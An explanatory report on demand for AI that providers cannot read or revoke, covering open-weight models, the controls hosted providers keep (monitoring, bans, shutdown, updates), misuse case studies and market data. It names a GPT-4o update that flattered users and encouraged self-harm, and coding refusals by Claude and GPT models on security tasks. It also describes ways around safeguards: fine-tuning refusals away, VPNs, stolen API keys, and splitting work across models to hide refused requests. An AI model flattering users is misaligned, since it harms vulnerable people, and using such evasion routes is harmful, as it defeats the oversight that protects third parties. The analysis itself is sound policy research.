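# Consumer demand for AI that providers cannot revoke, and what it does to their safety controls

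## What can an AI provider see, block and switch off, and who can escape it?

Most people who use an AI model don't have a copy of it. They use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and is reached over the internet through a website or an app. The company that develops the model, and usually also runs it for customers, is the provider. Two of the largest providers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can check requests for signs of harmful use (misuse monitoring), end one customer's access (usage revocation), withdraw the model for everyone (remote shutdown) and change how the model behaves (a safety update, when the reason is safety).

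Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run them. A working copy is unrevocable AI because it keeps working whatever the developer later decides. Some buyers want this, and companies now sell products on the promise that nobody can read or switch off the customer's AI. Whether such demand undermines providers' safety controls depends first on where each control operates, because customers who leave a provider do not escape all of its controls at once.

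### What happens to a prompt

Before a hosted model processes a request, the provider's servers look up the customer's account and apply the rules attached to it. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes rules that limit how fast a customer may send requests, how much they may use in total and which models they may reach. Usage revocation takes effect at this check, where the servers reject requests from accounts the provider has closed. Remote shutdown also takes effect here, but the servers reject every customer's requests. OpenAI shut down its Videos API, which let other companies' software generate video, in this way on 24 September 2026.

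If the account is in good standing, the prompt goes on to the model while automated checks run alongside. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, versions of Claude that the company has prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation each. When a classifier finds that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the prompt to steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer entirely. Anthropic also compares images uploaded to its own apps with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

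Training gives the model its own defences. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's statement on its first model rated "Critical" for hacking ability, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI gives accounts it considers higher risk a stricter version of the model, which refuses a wider range of security questions. When the model carries out a long task by itself, further classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop the work midway.

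A provider can still examine a conversation after replying. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain both prompts and answers. Stored logs let a provider look for patterns across messages. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses each account's summaries to catch things like automated influence campaigns, in which each message looks harmless alone. Depending on what it finds, the company may warn the customer or close the account. Closing the account makes the access check reject the customer's later requests.

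A provider makes safety updates by changing the model or its filters on the server, and every user gets the new version with their next request, whether they want it or not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated that model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

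### Six distances from the provider

The GPT-4o and gpt-oss cases fall on either side of the boundary that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats as critical, the public release of a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. This is true for the developer, but buyers have more than two options, and in some of them a different company has the controls that the developer has lost.

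Providers have the most control over their ordinary hosted services, where all the mechanisms described above apply. On its consumer plans, Anthropic retains users' messages and Claude's answers.

Some business customers get a hosted service that stores no prompts, known as zero data retention. Providers still keep some data under these agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material. But they cannot review a customer's earlier prompts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks for such customers judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several. Both companies responded in 2026 with designs in which the customer holds the stored data, or the keys to it, and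 automated systems search it for misuse.

An encrypted hosted service still runs the model on a company's servers, but inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to hide its contents from the server's operator. The operator therefore cannot routinely read prompts, though it may be able to run automatic checks inside the sealed part. The operator still decides which accounts to serve, which model to load and whether to keep the machines on.

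When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the user pays a company that runs a model someone else developed, and the developer is no longer involved. The developer may have asked for contact details and a signed usage policy before the download, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that these steps record who obtained a model and cannot constrain what they do with it. Licences have also done little to constrain use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

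The host, however, has the prompts on its own servers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) outlines how a cloud company that serves a model could keep and inspect particular logs only when an automatic signal points to a particular kind of misuse. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models, and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. But Ansari adds that this readiness assumes a cooperative deployer, meaning a host that wants the controls to work, and a host that attracts customers by promising not to look hardly fits that description. Expelling a user also achieves little when other hosts offer the same weights. Some platforms, such as OpenRouter, put many hosts behind one interface and pass requests between them.

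Self-hosting means running the model on a machine that the user controls, whether owned or rented. The owner of rented hardware keeps a little control, because they know who pays and can end the contract. But *Comprehensive AI governance* suggests that monitoring the content when customers run their own models on rented hardware might need advances in confidential computing, the field that includes trusted execution environments. An organisation that runs a server for its staff is the host, so it can monitor how they use it.

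The last option is to run the model on a personal device. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that data centres are easier to oversee because they require investment and a physical presence, whereas a laptop running a model offline gives an overseer no comparable point of control. Personal devices also limit how capable the model can be. Developers shrink models for small machines by storing the weights with less precision, which reduces quality somewhat, and the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power.

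The table shows which of the four controls survives in each case, and in whose hands.

| Way of using AI | Misuse monitoring | Usage revocation | Remote shutdown | Safety updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Yes: live checks and stored logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once |
| Hosted service that stores no prompts | In part: live checks, but no search of past prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once |
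| Encrypted hosted service | Account data and usage patterns; content only if checks run inside the sealed part | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | By the host, if it chooses; not by the developer | By the host, from its own service only | By the host, of its own service only | If the host installs them |
| Self-hosted server | No | No, though a hardware landlord can end the rental | No | If the user installs them |
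| Personal device | No | No | No | If the user installs them |

Safety updates are the one control that the user of a private copy can choose to keep. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, says that the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where people downstream voluntarily adopt it.

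One safeguard not in the table, the model's trained habit of refusing, is part of the weights themselves, but it is weak. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can often remove it. Most users lack the skill to do this, but a more capable group can do it once and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards.

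Escape is also less complete at the bottom of the table than it looks, because people who run models at home still depend on others for new ones. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open weights, has become close to an "obligatory passage point" for these users. If such a site takes a model down, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, many casual malicious users will fail to find it, although a determined one can look for a copy elsewhere. No one can revoke a model that a user has already downloaded, but the user has no guarantee of getting the next one.

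### Privacy and independence are different purchases

People who object to provider control tend to treat two complaints as one. They want privacy, meaning that nobody reads what they do with the AI, and independence, meaning that nobody can stop them from using it. The table shows that a buyer can have either without the other. The operator of an encrypted service can close a customer's account or retire the model without having read anything the customer wrote. If the customer instead uses an open-weight model through a third-party host, no single company can take the model away, because the customer can move to another host, but each host they use can read their prompts.

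Users' motives also differ. Sokhansanj mentions lawyers who fear that a provider's logs could expose client communications or even lead to the loss of legal privilege in court, and, separately, users who worry that a provider will raise its prices, restrict access or discontinue the service. Sufficiently strong encryption would address the lawyers' concerns, but it would not help someone whose business depends on a model that the provider can withdraw.

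Revocation still depends partly on monitoring, though, because monitoring supplies much of the evidence for it. A provider that cannot see content can still cut off a country, or an account that pays with a stolen card, using content-blind controls that work from account data, behaviour patterns and user reports. It can also still cut off a paying customer in good standing who repeatedly asks for malware, but it has largely lost the means of finding that customer.

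Privacy on a hosted service also depends on the provider continuing to grant it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the help page for the company's most capable models, sets a default minimum of 30 days' data retention for them, both on Anthropic's own platforms and on outside cloud platforms. Eligible businesses may use some of these models without retention for a transitional period, but Anthropic "may modify or withdraw" that arrangement. OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. A buyer who wants privacy that no company can take back therefore needs independence, which means choosing from the last two rows of the table.

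### Whom a control protects

It also matters whether a control protects the user, other people or the seller. Encrypted messaging, copy protection and self-hosted software have all given users a chance to get rid of controls of one kind or another, so their history is a way to test whether the kind of control makes a difference.

Withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o mainly protected the people talking to it. Blocks on malware, weapons instructions and child abuse images protect people outside the conversation. Usage quotas and bans on resale protect the provider's income, and many people try to get around them. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* collected 513 open-source projects that draw on free AI access, with routes into 64 services.

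Buyers have a self-interested reason to keep the controls that protect the user, but not the others. Still, many people would not want a tool that helps a stranger build a weapon, and a business may keep filters for legal reasons. OpenAI, for instance, makes its zero-retention customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. Users also don't always welcome controls meant to protect them. OpenAI plans to make chats private even from its own employees, except that automated systems may pass threats to someone's life to a human reviewer. A person who is thinking of suicide may well resent that exception more than any other.

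A hosted service bundles the three kinds together, often in the same system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a single monitoring system that searches a rolling window of a company's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that somebody has stolen the company's login credentials. A bank that wants the warning about stolen credentials also gets the search for weapons work, and has little reason to object. If the bank ran the model on its own server, it could keep a filter that protects its staff and data and delete the one that protects strangers. Casper and colleagues call safety tools that sit outside the model "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model itself.

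## How much misuse do provider controls stop?

If a bank moves its AI to its own server and deletes the filter for weapons work, how much protection everyone else loses depends on how much misuse the filter was stopping. Most public evidence on this comes from providers' reports of the misuse they find on their own services. Providers know much less about the misusers they miss, and they learn about those who use other models mostly by accident.

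### What providers caught in 2025 and 2026

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two covert influence campaigns. Russian operators had used ChatGPT to help run the Social Research Center, a front organisation in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators forged documents presented as leaks and wrote scripts for fake recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, so the campaign had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it.

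OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5 on its 1-to-6 scale of how widely influence campaigns spread, on which few rise above 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The Bolivian government issued an official denial in response to one of the Russian group's fake recordings, which was about a plan to shut off the water in La Paz.

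Yet ChatGPT may have contributed little to that reach. The Russian operators seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and the centre's unwitting employees produced much of its published material. Losing the accounts was probably only an inconvenience. The monitoring was more useful as a source of intelligence, because the internal reports discussed wages and hiring, which suggested to OpenAI that the Russians actually controlled the centre. If the operators had drafted those reports on a model of their own, OpenAI would not have seen them.

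Most of the influence campaigns that providers catch are much smaller. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that in three months of 2025, OpenAI disrupted ten malicious operations of various kinds, four of them probably Chinese. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more networks from China. Their posts about data centres and tariffs drew almost no reaction, and OpenAI placed both networks in the lowest category.

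Banning hackers and fraudsters may protect later victims, but they have often done serious damage before a provider stops them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group had targeted more than 20 organisations and copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. A lone French-speaking activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics and taken records of party members and donors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI based that estimate on the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

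Anthropic has a better chance of acting early against influence campaigns, because operators use AI to choose targets and draft material before they publish anything. After publication, however, it depends on outside evidence, and sometimes on outsiders to find the campaign at all. After a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, it discovered a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast propaganda through a local radio station. It caught another network, which a French advertising agency ran through about 70 invented news sites, after the sites had published at least 8,913 articles but before they had built a real audience.

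A larger sample suggests that monitoring catches many hackers early in their work. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of users Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to study them, so the proportions may not hold for everyone it bans.

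Providers also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI's own figures show 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files with known abuse images. A match can lead the police to someone who possesses such images, even if that person never asked Claude to produce anything.

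### Why the counts do not measure harm prevented

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose almost eightyfold in a year, but abuse did not necessarily rise as much. OpenAI attributed the increase to user growth and to new ways of uploading images, which gave its scanners more to examine. It also notes that one user or image can lead to several reports. A provider that improved its scanners would also report more cases, even if its users' behavior stayed the same.

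Most of the 2025 reports connecting generative AI with child exploitation contained nothing investigators could act on, so their total is a poor measure of how many children were protected. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million of these reports. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of them, none with actionable information. About 133,000 more, from other sources, did not explain how anyone had used the technology. Just over 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate them.

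Ban totals are also a weak measure of how much misuse provider controls stop. Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. But its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several grounds for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported country. A software developer banned on that ground is counted the same as a malware author, and one person who opens fifty accounts can be counted fifty times.

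The totals also don't measure how much misuse went unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-assisted crime remain limited. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most capable classes of model, and points to their strong safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found none if attackers had evaded detection.

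Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes new accounts linked to a Russian campaign that the company had exposed a year earlier. OpenAI does not serve Russia, Iran or China, yet operators from all three reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic has seen users switch between accounts and register with foreign phone numbers.

Finally, some of the operations would have failed anyway. OpenAI found that one Russian user had asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and that different accounts on X had published six of them. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, roughly in line with each account's follower count. Banning an operator who has no audience prevents little harm, but it counts the same in the statistics as banning one with a large audience.

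### Who leaves matters more than how many

In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 users, 1,000 of whom misuse it, and monitoring catches 60% of the misusers, or 600. Then 10% of the ordinary users and 50% of the misusers leave for models that nobody monitors. The provider keeps about 90% of its users but, still catching 60% of the remaining misusers, now catches only 300.

| Who leaves | Users remaining | Misusers caught | Misusers not caught, on or off the service |
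|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 10% of ordinary users, 10% of misusers | 900,000 | 540 | 460 |
| 10% of ordinary users, 50% of misusers | 899,600 | 300 | 700 |
| 50% of ordinary users, 10% of misusers | 500,400 | 540 | 460 |

The last two columns do not change when ordinary users leave. A provider could lose half its customers to privacy products and still catch nearly as many misusers as before. It could also lose much of its protective effect while losing few customers, and it would not see the problem in its own statistics. In the third row, monitoring still catches 60% of the misusers on the service, and misusers have fallen from 0.1% of users to less than 0.06%. The service looks safer, although the number of uncaught misusers, including those who left, has risen from 400 to 700.

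The number caught also depends on which misusers leave. The figure of 300 assumes that the 500 who left were as easy to catch as those who stayed. If the leavers include all 400 careful misusers whom monitoring would have missed, the provider still catches 500. If they all come from the 600 it would have caught, perhaps because earlier bans drove them away, it catches only 100.

Misusers who leave may also have to accept a weaker model. Suppose each misuser whom monitoring misses does one unit of harm, a caught misuser does none, and harm is proportional to the model's capability. Before anyone leaves, total harm is 400 units. After half the misusers leave, the 200 whom the provider still misses do 200 units, and the 500 leavers do up to 500 more. If the leavers' new model is as capable as the old one, total harm rises to 700. If it has 40% of the capability, the total stays at 400. With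 anything weaker, the total falls, because the loss of capability reduces the leavers' harm more than monitoring did.

The break-even point equals the share of misusers whom monitoring misses, here 40%. Monitoring that caught 90% would lower it to 10%, so departures add more harm when the provider's controls are better. However, providers often catch people late, as the cases above show. If a caught misuser has already done half a unit of harm, misusers on the service do 0.7 units on average, and leaving increases harm only if the new model offers more than 70% of the old one's capability.

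### Where misusers go

Displacement, meaning misuse that moves to an uncontrolled service instead of stopping, is hard to observe because a provider normally cannot see what users do after they leave. OpenAI learned of one case because the user came back. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user submitted described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models.

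The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI examined on one of the campaign's channels had more than four views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. People who escape an AI provider's controls still have to get past the controls of the services where they find their victims or audiences.

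Displacement can also be partial. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several models for one operation. The returning Stop News campaign, for instance, made videos with other companies' tools. A misuser can keep a hosted account for editing and translation and take refused requests elsewhere. The provider then sees mainly the innocent-looking part of the work.

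Other misusers go to considerable trouble to keep using hosted models. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account, and blended the traffic with that of the keys' owners. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group evidently thought a better model was worth the effort, even though anyone can download an open-weight one. But Anthropic points out that stolen keys also give the thief computing power at someone else's expense and hide the thief behind the owner's identity.

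Criminals may also face drawbacks when they leave commercial providers. The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, advertised it as private, self-hosted AI to buyers who wanted independence from providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) reports that Google found the toolkit actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, so the sellers were reselling access to providers' models. Sellers of such tools may have found open-weight models too weak, or merely less convenient to run.

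Convenience could also explain why the two Chinese networks of 2026 used ChatGPT when Chinese open-weight models were available, though OpenAI says it cannot determine the reason. Capability is unlikely to be decisive, at least for short political comments. The six posts on X came from the same prompt, but the largest audience was more than 2,000 times the smallest, so a slightly clumsier model would probably have served the operators as well. Breaking into a defended network requires a much more capable model. A shift to open-weight models should therefore undermine controls on propaganda sooner than controls on advanced hacking, unless those models become good enough for both.

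### What the controls cost

Monitoring also harms people who have done nothing wrong, and the harm grows with the number of ordinary users it checks. If the monitoring in the example wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary users, it flags 999 innocent people along with the 600 misusers. After the departures, it flags 899 innocent people and 300 misusers. The number of innocent people flagged for each misuser caught therefore rises from about 1.7 to 3, even though the monitoring has not changed.

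Appeals give some idea of how often real providers make mistakes. In the first half of 2026, people appealed against 398,000 of Anthropic's bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about 11% of appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous six months. The 3.3% figure comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, which took it from Anthropic's data. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the rate among appeals too high. But the 42,000 reversals are a minimum for the number of wrongful bans, because some people never appeal and Anthropic may reject some valid appeals.

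Monitoring for misuse reduces privacy even for users who are never banned. OpenAI needed access to the Cambodian scammers' conversations to catch them, and it publicly reported that one had asked for tax advice and given "scammer" as an occupation. People discuss illnesses, debts and legal disputes with the same chatbot, and a provider that keeps those conversations for misuse monitoring creates a record that hackers can steal and authorities can demand.

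Governments demand such records, though not often relative to the number of ChatGPT users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's own reports expose far more users to the police, since it sent about 160 times as many reports to NCMEC in the same period. Civil courts can also order a company to produce stored records, which is why some of the lawyers mentioned earlier worry about their clients' communications. A provider can reduce this exposure by deleting conversations immediately, but then it can't run the searches across past messages described earlier.

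## Do buyers want independence and privacy, or lower prices?

Use of open-weight models grew enormously in 2026, but that growth doesn't show how many buyers want independence and privacy. Buyers who want nobody else to be able to read their prompts or switch off their AI have to start with an open-weight model. But these models also cost much less than closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Buyers who only want a lower price usually rent an open-weight model from a company that can read their prompts and close their account.

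### A growing share of one marketplace

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from dozens of companies. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that hosts charge for. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 and took over 95% of the revenue. Open models had about a fifth of the use but 4% of the revenue because closed models cost about six times as much per token.

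Two 2025 studies reached different conclusions about where the share was heading, and both were out of date within a year. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that the share had reached about a third by late 2025 and thought it had settled near 30%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected data from OpenRouter's public pages and found that the share was consistently below 30% and had been falling since August.

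| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | Not given | OpenRouter |
| Week of 9 November 2026 | 73% | Not given | OpenRouter |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | A little over 25% | OpenRouter |

The later figures come from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which emphasises that closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of spending. Open models' share of spending had still grown roughly sixfold since mid-2025, though different analysts calculated the earlier and later shares. The November shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open model.

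By June 2026, the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) lists them from a Mozilla report: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, Tencent's Hy3 Preview, MiniMax M3 and Owl Alpha, whose developer was anonymous. Chinese companies made the first four. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that in one week of October, Chinese models held all five top places and DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens.

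### Why closed models still received more requests

Closed models still led by number of requests in June. Google took 28.7% of OpenRouter's requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together took about 20%. The two rankings differ because requests vary widely in length. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, the request at each step includes its instructions, files and earlier results, so it may read the same material hundreds of times. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behaved like a person typing.

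Suppose a programmer's agent sends 100 requests of that size to an open model while a colleague asks a closed model 100 questions. Each model receives half the requests, but the open model processes 96% of the tokens.

Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, when they made only 21% of the requests. Much of the rise in open models' share therefore reflects a change in which models agents run on. It is weak evidence of how many people have left closed models, because an agent that rereads its own code a hundred times uses more tokens without adding to the number of people whom a provider can no longer monitor.

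Billing data suggest that price mattered to businesses running agents. In early January 2026, agent accounts paid more per million tokens than human accounts ($1.00 against $0.82), but by November they paid less ($0.12 against $0.41). Switching to cheaper models explains only part of the fall, because hosts also give a large discount on material that a model has recently read, and agents send a lot of it.

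OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it had a share of just under 1% in 2025. Their data leave out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, image and video generation, and models that people run on their own machines. Nagle tells Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that the marketplace attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to let them swap one model for another. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic probably use open models less. Counting self-hosted use would raise the open share, but there is no central record of it.

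When announcing its report, Mozilla combined figures from different periods, saying that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and capture 4% of the revenue. The one-third figure is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, while the 4% comes from earlier months, when their share was a fifth. At the price gap that Nagle and Yue measured, a third of the tokens would have brought in nearly 8% of the revenue.

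### What developers want from open models

Buyers would have switched to open models sooner if they had cared only about price. According to Eastwood, a million tokens in mid-2025 cost $1.86 on average from a closed model and 23 cents from an open one. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones when they came out and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Yet Nagle and Yue found customers paying for closed models when a cheaper open model scored better on the same tests. They estimate that switching in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025.

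Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why buyers stayed, including the cost of rebuilding software around a new model, trust in a familiar brand and distrust of foreign developers, but they could not tell which mattered most. Test scores may also fail to capture qualities that buyers notice in daily use. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that open models had a smaller share than closed models of equal measured intelligence, despite being about 90% cheaper. OpenRouter attributes the change in 2026 partly to open models becoming good enough for agents' work. Buyers seem to compare prices mainly among models they already consider adequate.

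Developers who choose open models give privacy as their main reason almost as often as cost. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of those who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy, Shrivastava reports. Only about 1,200 respondents used open models, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the survey can't show which motive is more common. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also credits both control and cost in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

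The answers give less clear evidence that buyers want independence. According to Mozilla, 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms and 26% prioritise ownership. Either could reflect a fear of losing access, but a company may also care about a licence because it wants to resell the product. The developers answered a month before two Claude models were withdrawn in June 2026, so their answers don't reflect any concern the withdrawal caused.

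Nearly two-thirds of the developers using open models also used closed ones. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, half of all respondents used both kinds, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. A developer might keep customer records on an open model and use Claude for code, in which case Anthropic could no longer see the records but could still close the developer's account.

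Open models were also less likely to get past the experimental stage. Of the developers who used them, 51% had them in a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap is smaller across the whole sample because more developers used open models; about 40% of all developers had an open model in a working product and 45% had a closed one. Developers complained most often about deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and few complained about the models' performance.

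A hosted service does these jobs for its customers, and many organisations evidently want somebody else to do them. Shrivastava reports that 67% of projects with support from an established technology vendor reached production, compared with 33% of those built and deployed entirely in-house. The vendors may have attracted better-funded projects, so their help may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that turns to open weights to escape one supplier may end up depending on another.

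### People who run their own models

The motives look different among people who already run a model themselves. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community devoted to doing this. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and chose heavily discussed threads from the relevant groups. One researcher coded these threads for recurring themes, and the team discussed the results.

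Members wanted both privacy and independence, for separate reasons. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another complained that a provider had changed its model without warning, which broke software that relied on it.

Many members also wanted fewer refusals. They found providers' safety filters paternalistic and used altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play. This motive matters more for safety than the other two because these buyers object to the safety filters themselves and would not return to a provider that promised privacy and a stable model. Most of the uses that Lee and colleagues describe are legal, though, and members tended to think bad actors would exist whether or not people could download models.

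Professional users meet refusals too. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared its Kimi K3 model with American rivals on 80 of its own coding tasks, some of which involved security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and gave a fallback response on 13, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol on 10. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page discloses these numbers because they affect the scores. A security company could reasonably choose an open model to avoid these interruptions, even if it didn't mind the price or Anthropic's logs.

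Cost was a reason for some r/LocalLLaMA members to run models at home and a reason for others not to. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest host, but this left out the cost of the hardware, and the job was unusually large. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. Several members also valued, for its own sake, the freedom to experiment without usage charges or monthly fees.

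The study identifies motives but cannot show how common they are, even on r/LocalLLaMA. It sampled the most discussed threads, which favours subjects people argue about, such as censorship, over a quiet preference for lower bills. People who tried local models and gave up are also less likely to post on the subreddit. Lee and colleagues report two different sample sizes, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, so it is unclear how much material supports the themes. The data end in January 2025, before open models became good enough for most agents' work.

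### Most open-weight use runs on a company's servers

OpenRouter measures only use that passes through its own systems and then through a host, either the model's developer or a third party. None of that use is self-hosted, so the 78% share includes people who gave up a closed model but no one who gave up hosted AI.

The best open models are so large that most people have little choice about where to run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI stores most of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 44 of them just to hold the weights, and more for the text the model is working on.

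K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, which saves a lot of computation but does not solve the storage problem. Its designers divided most of the network into 896 parts called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the machine has to keep all 896 ready. It could load experts from a disk as needed, but the model would then run very slowly.

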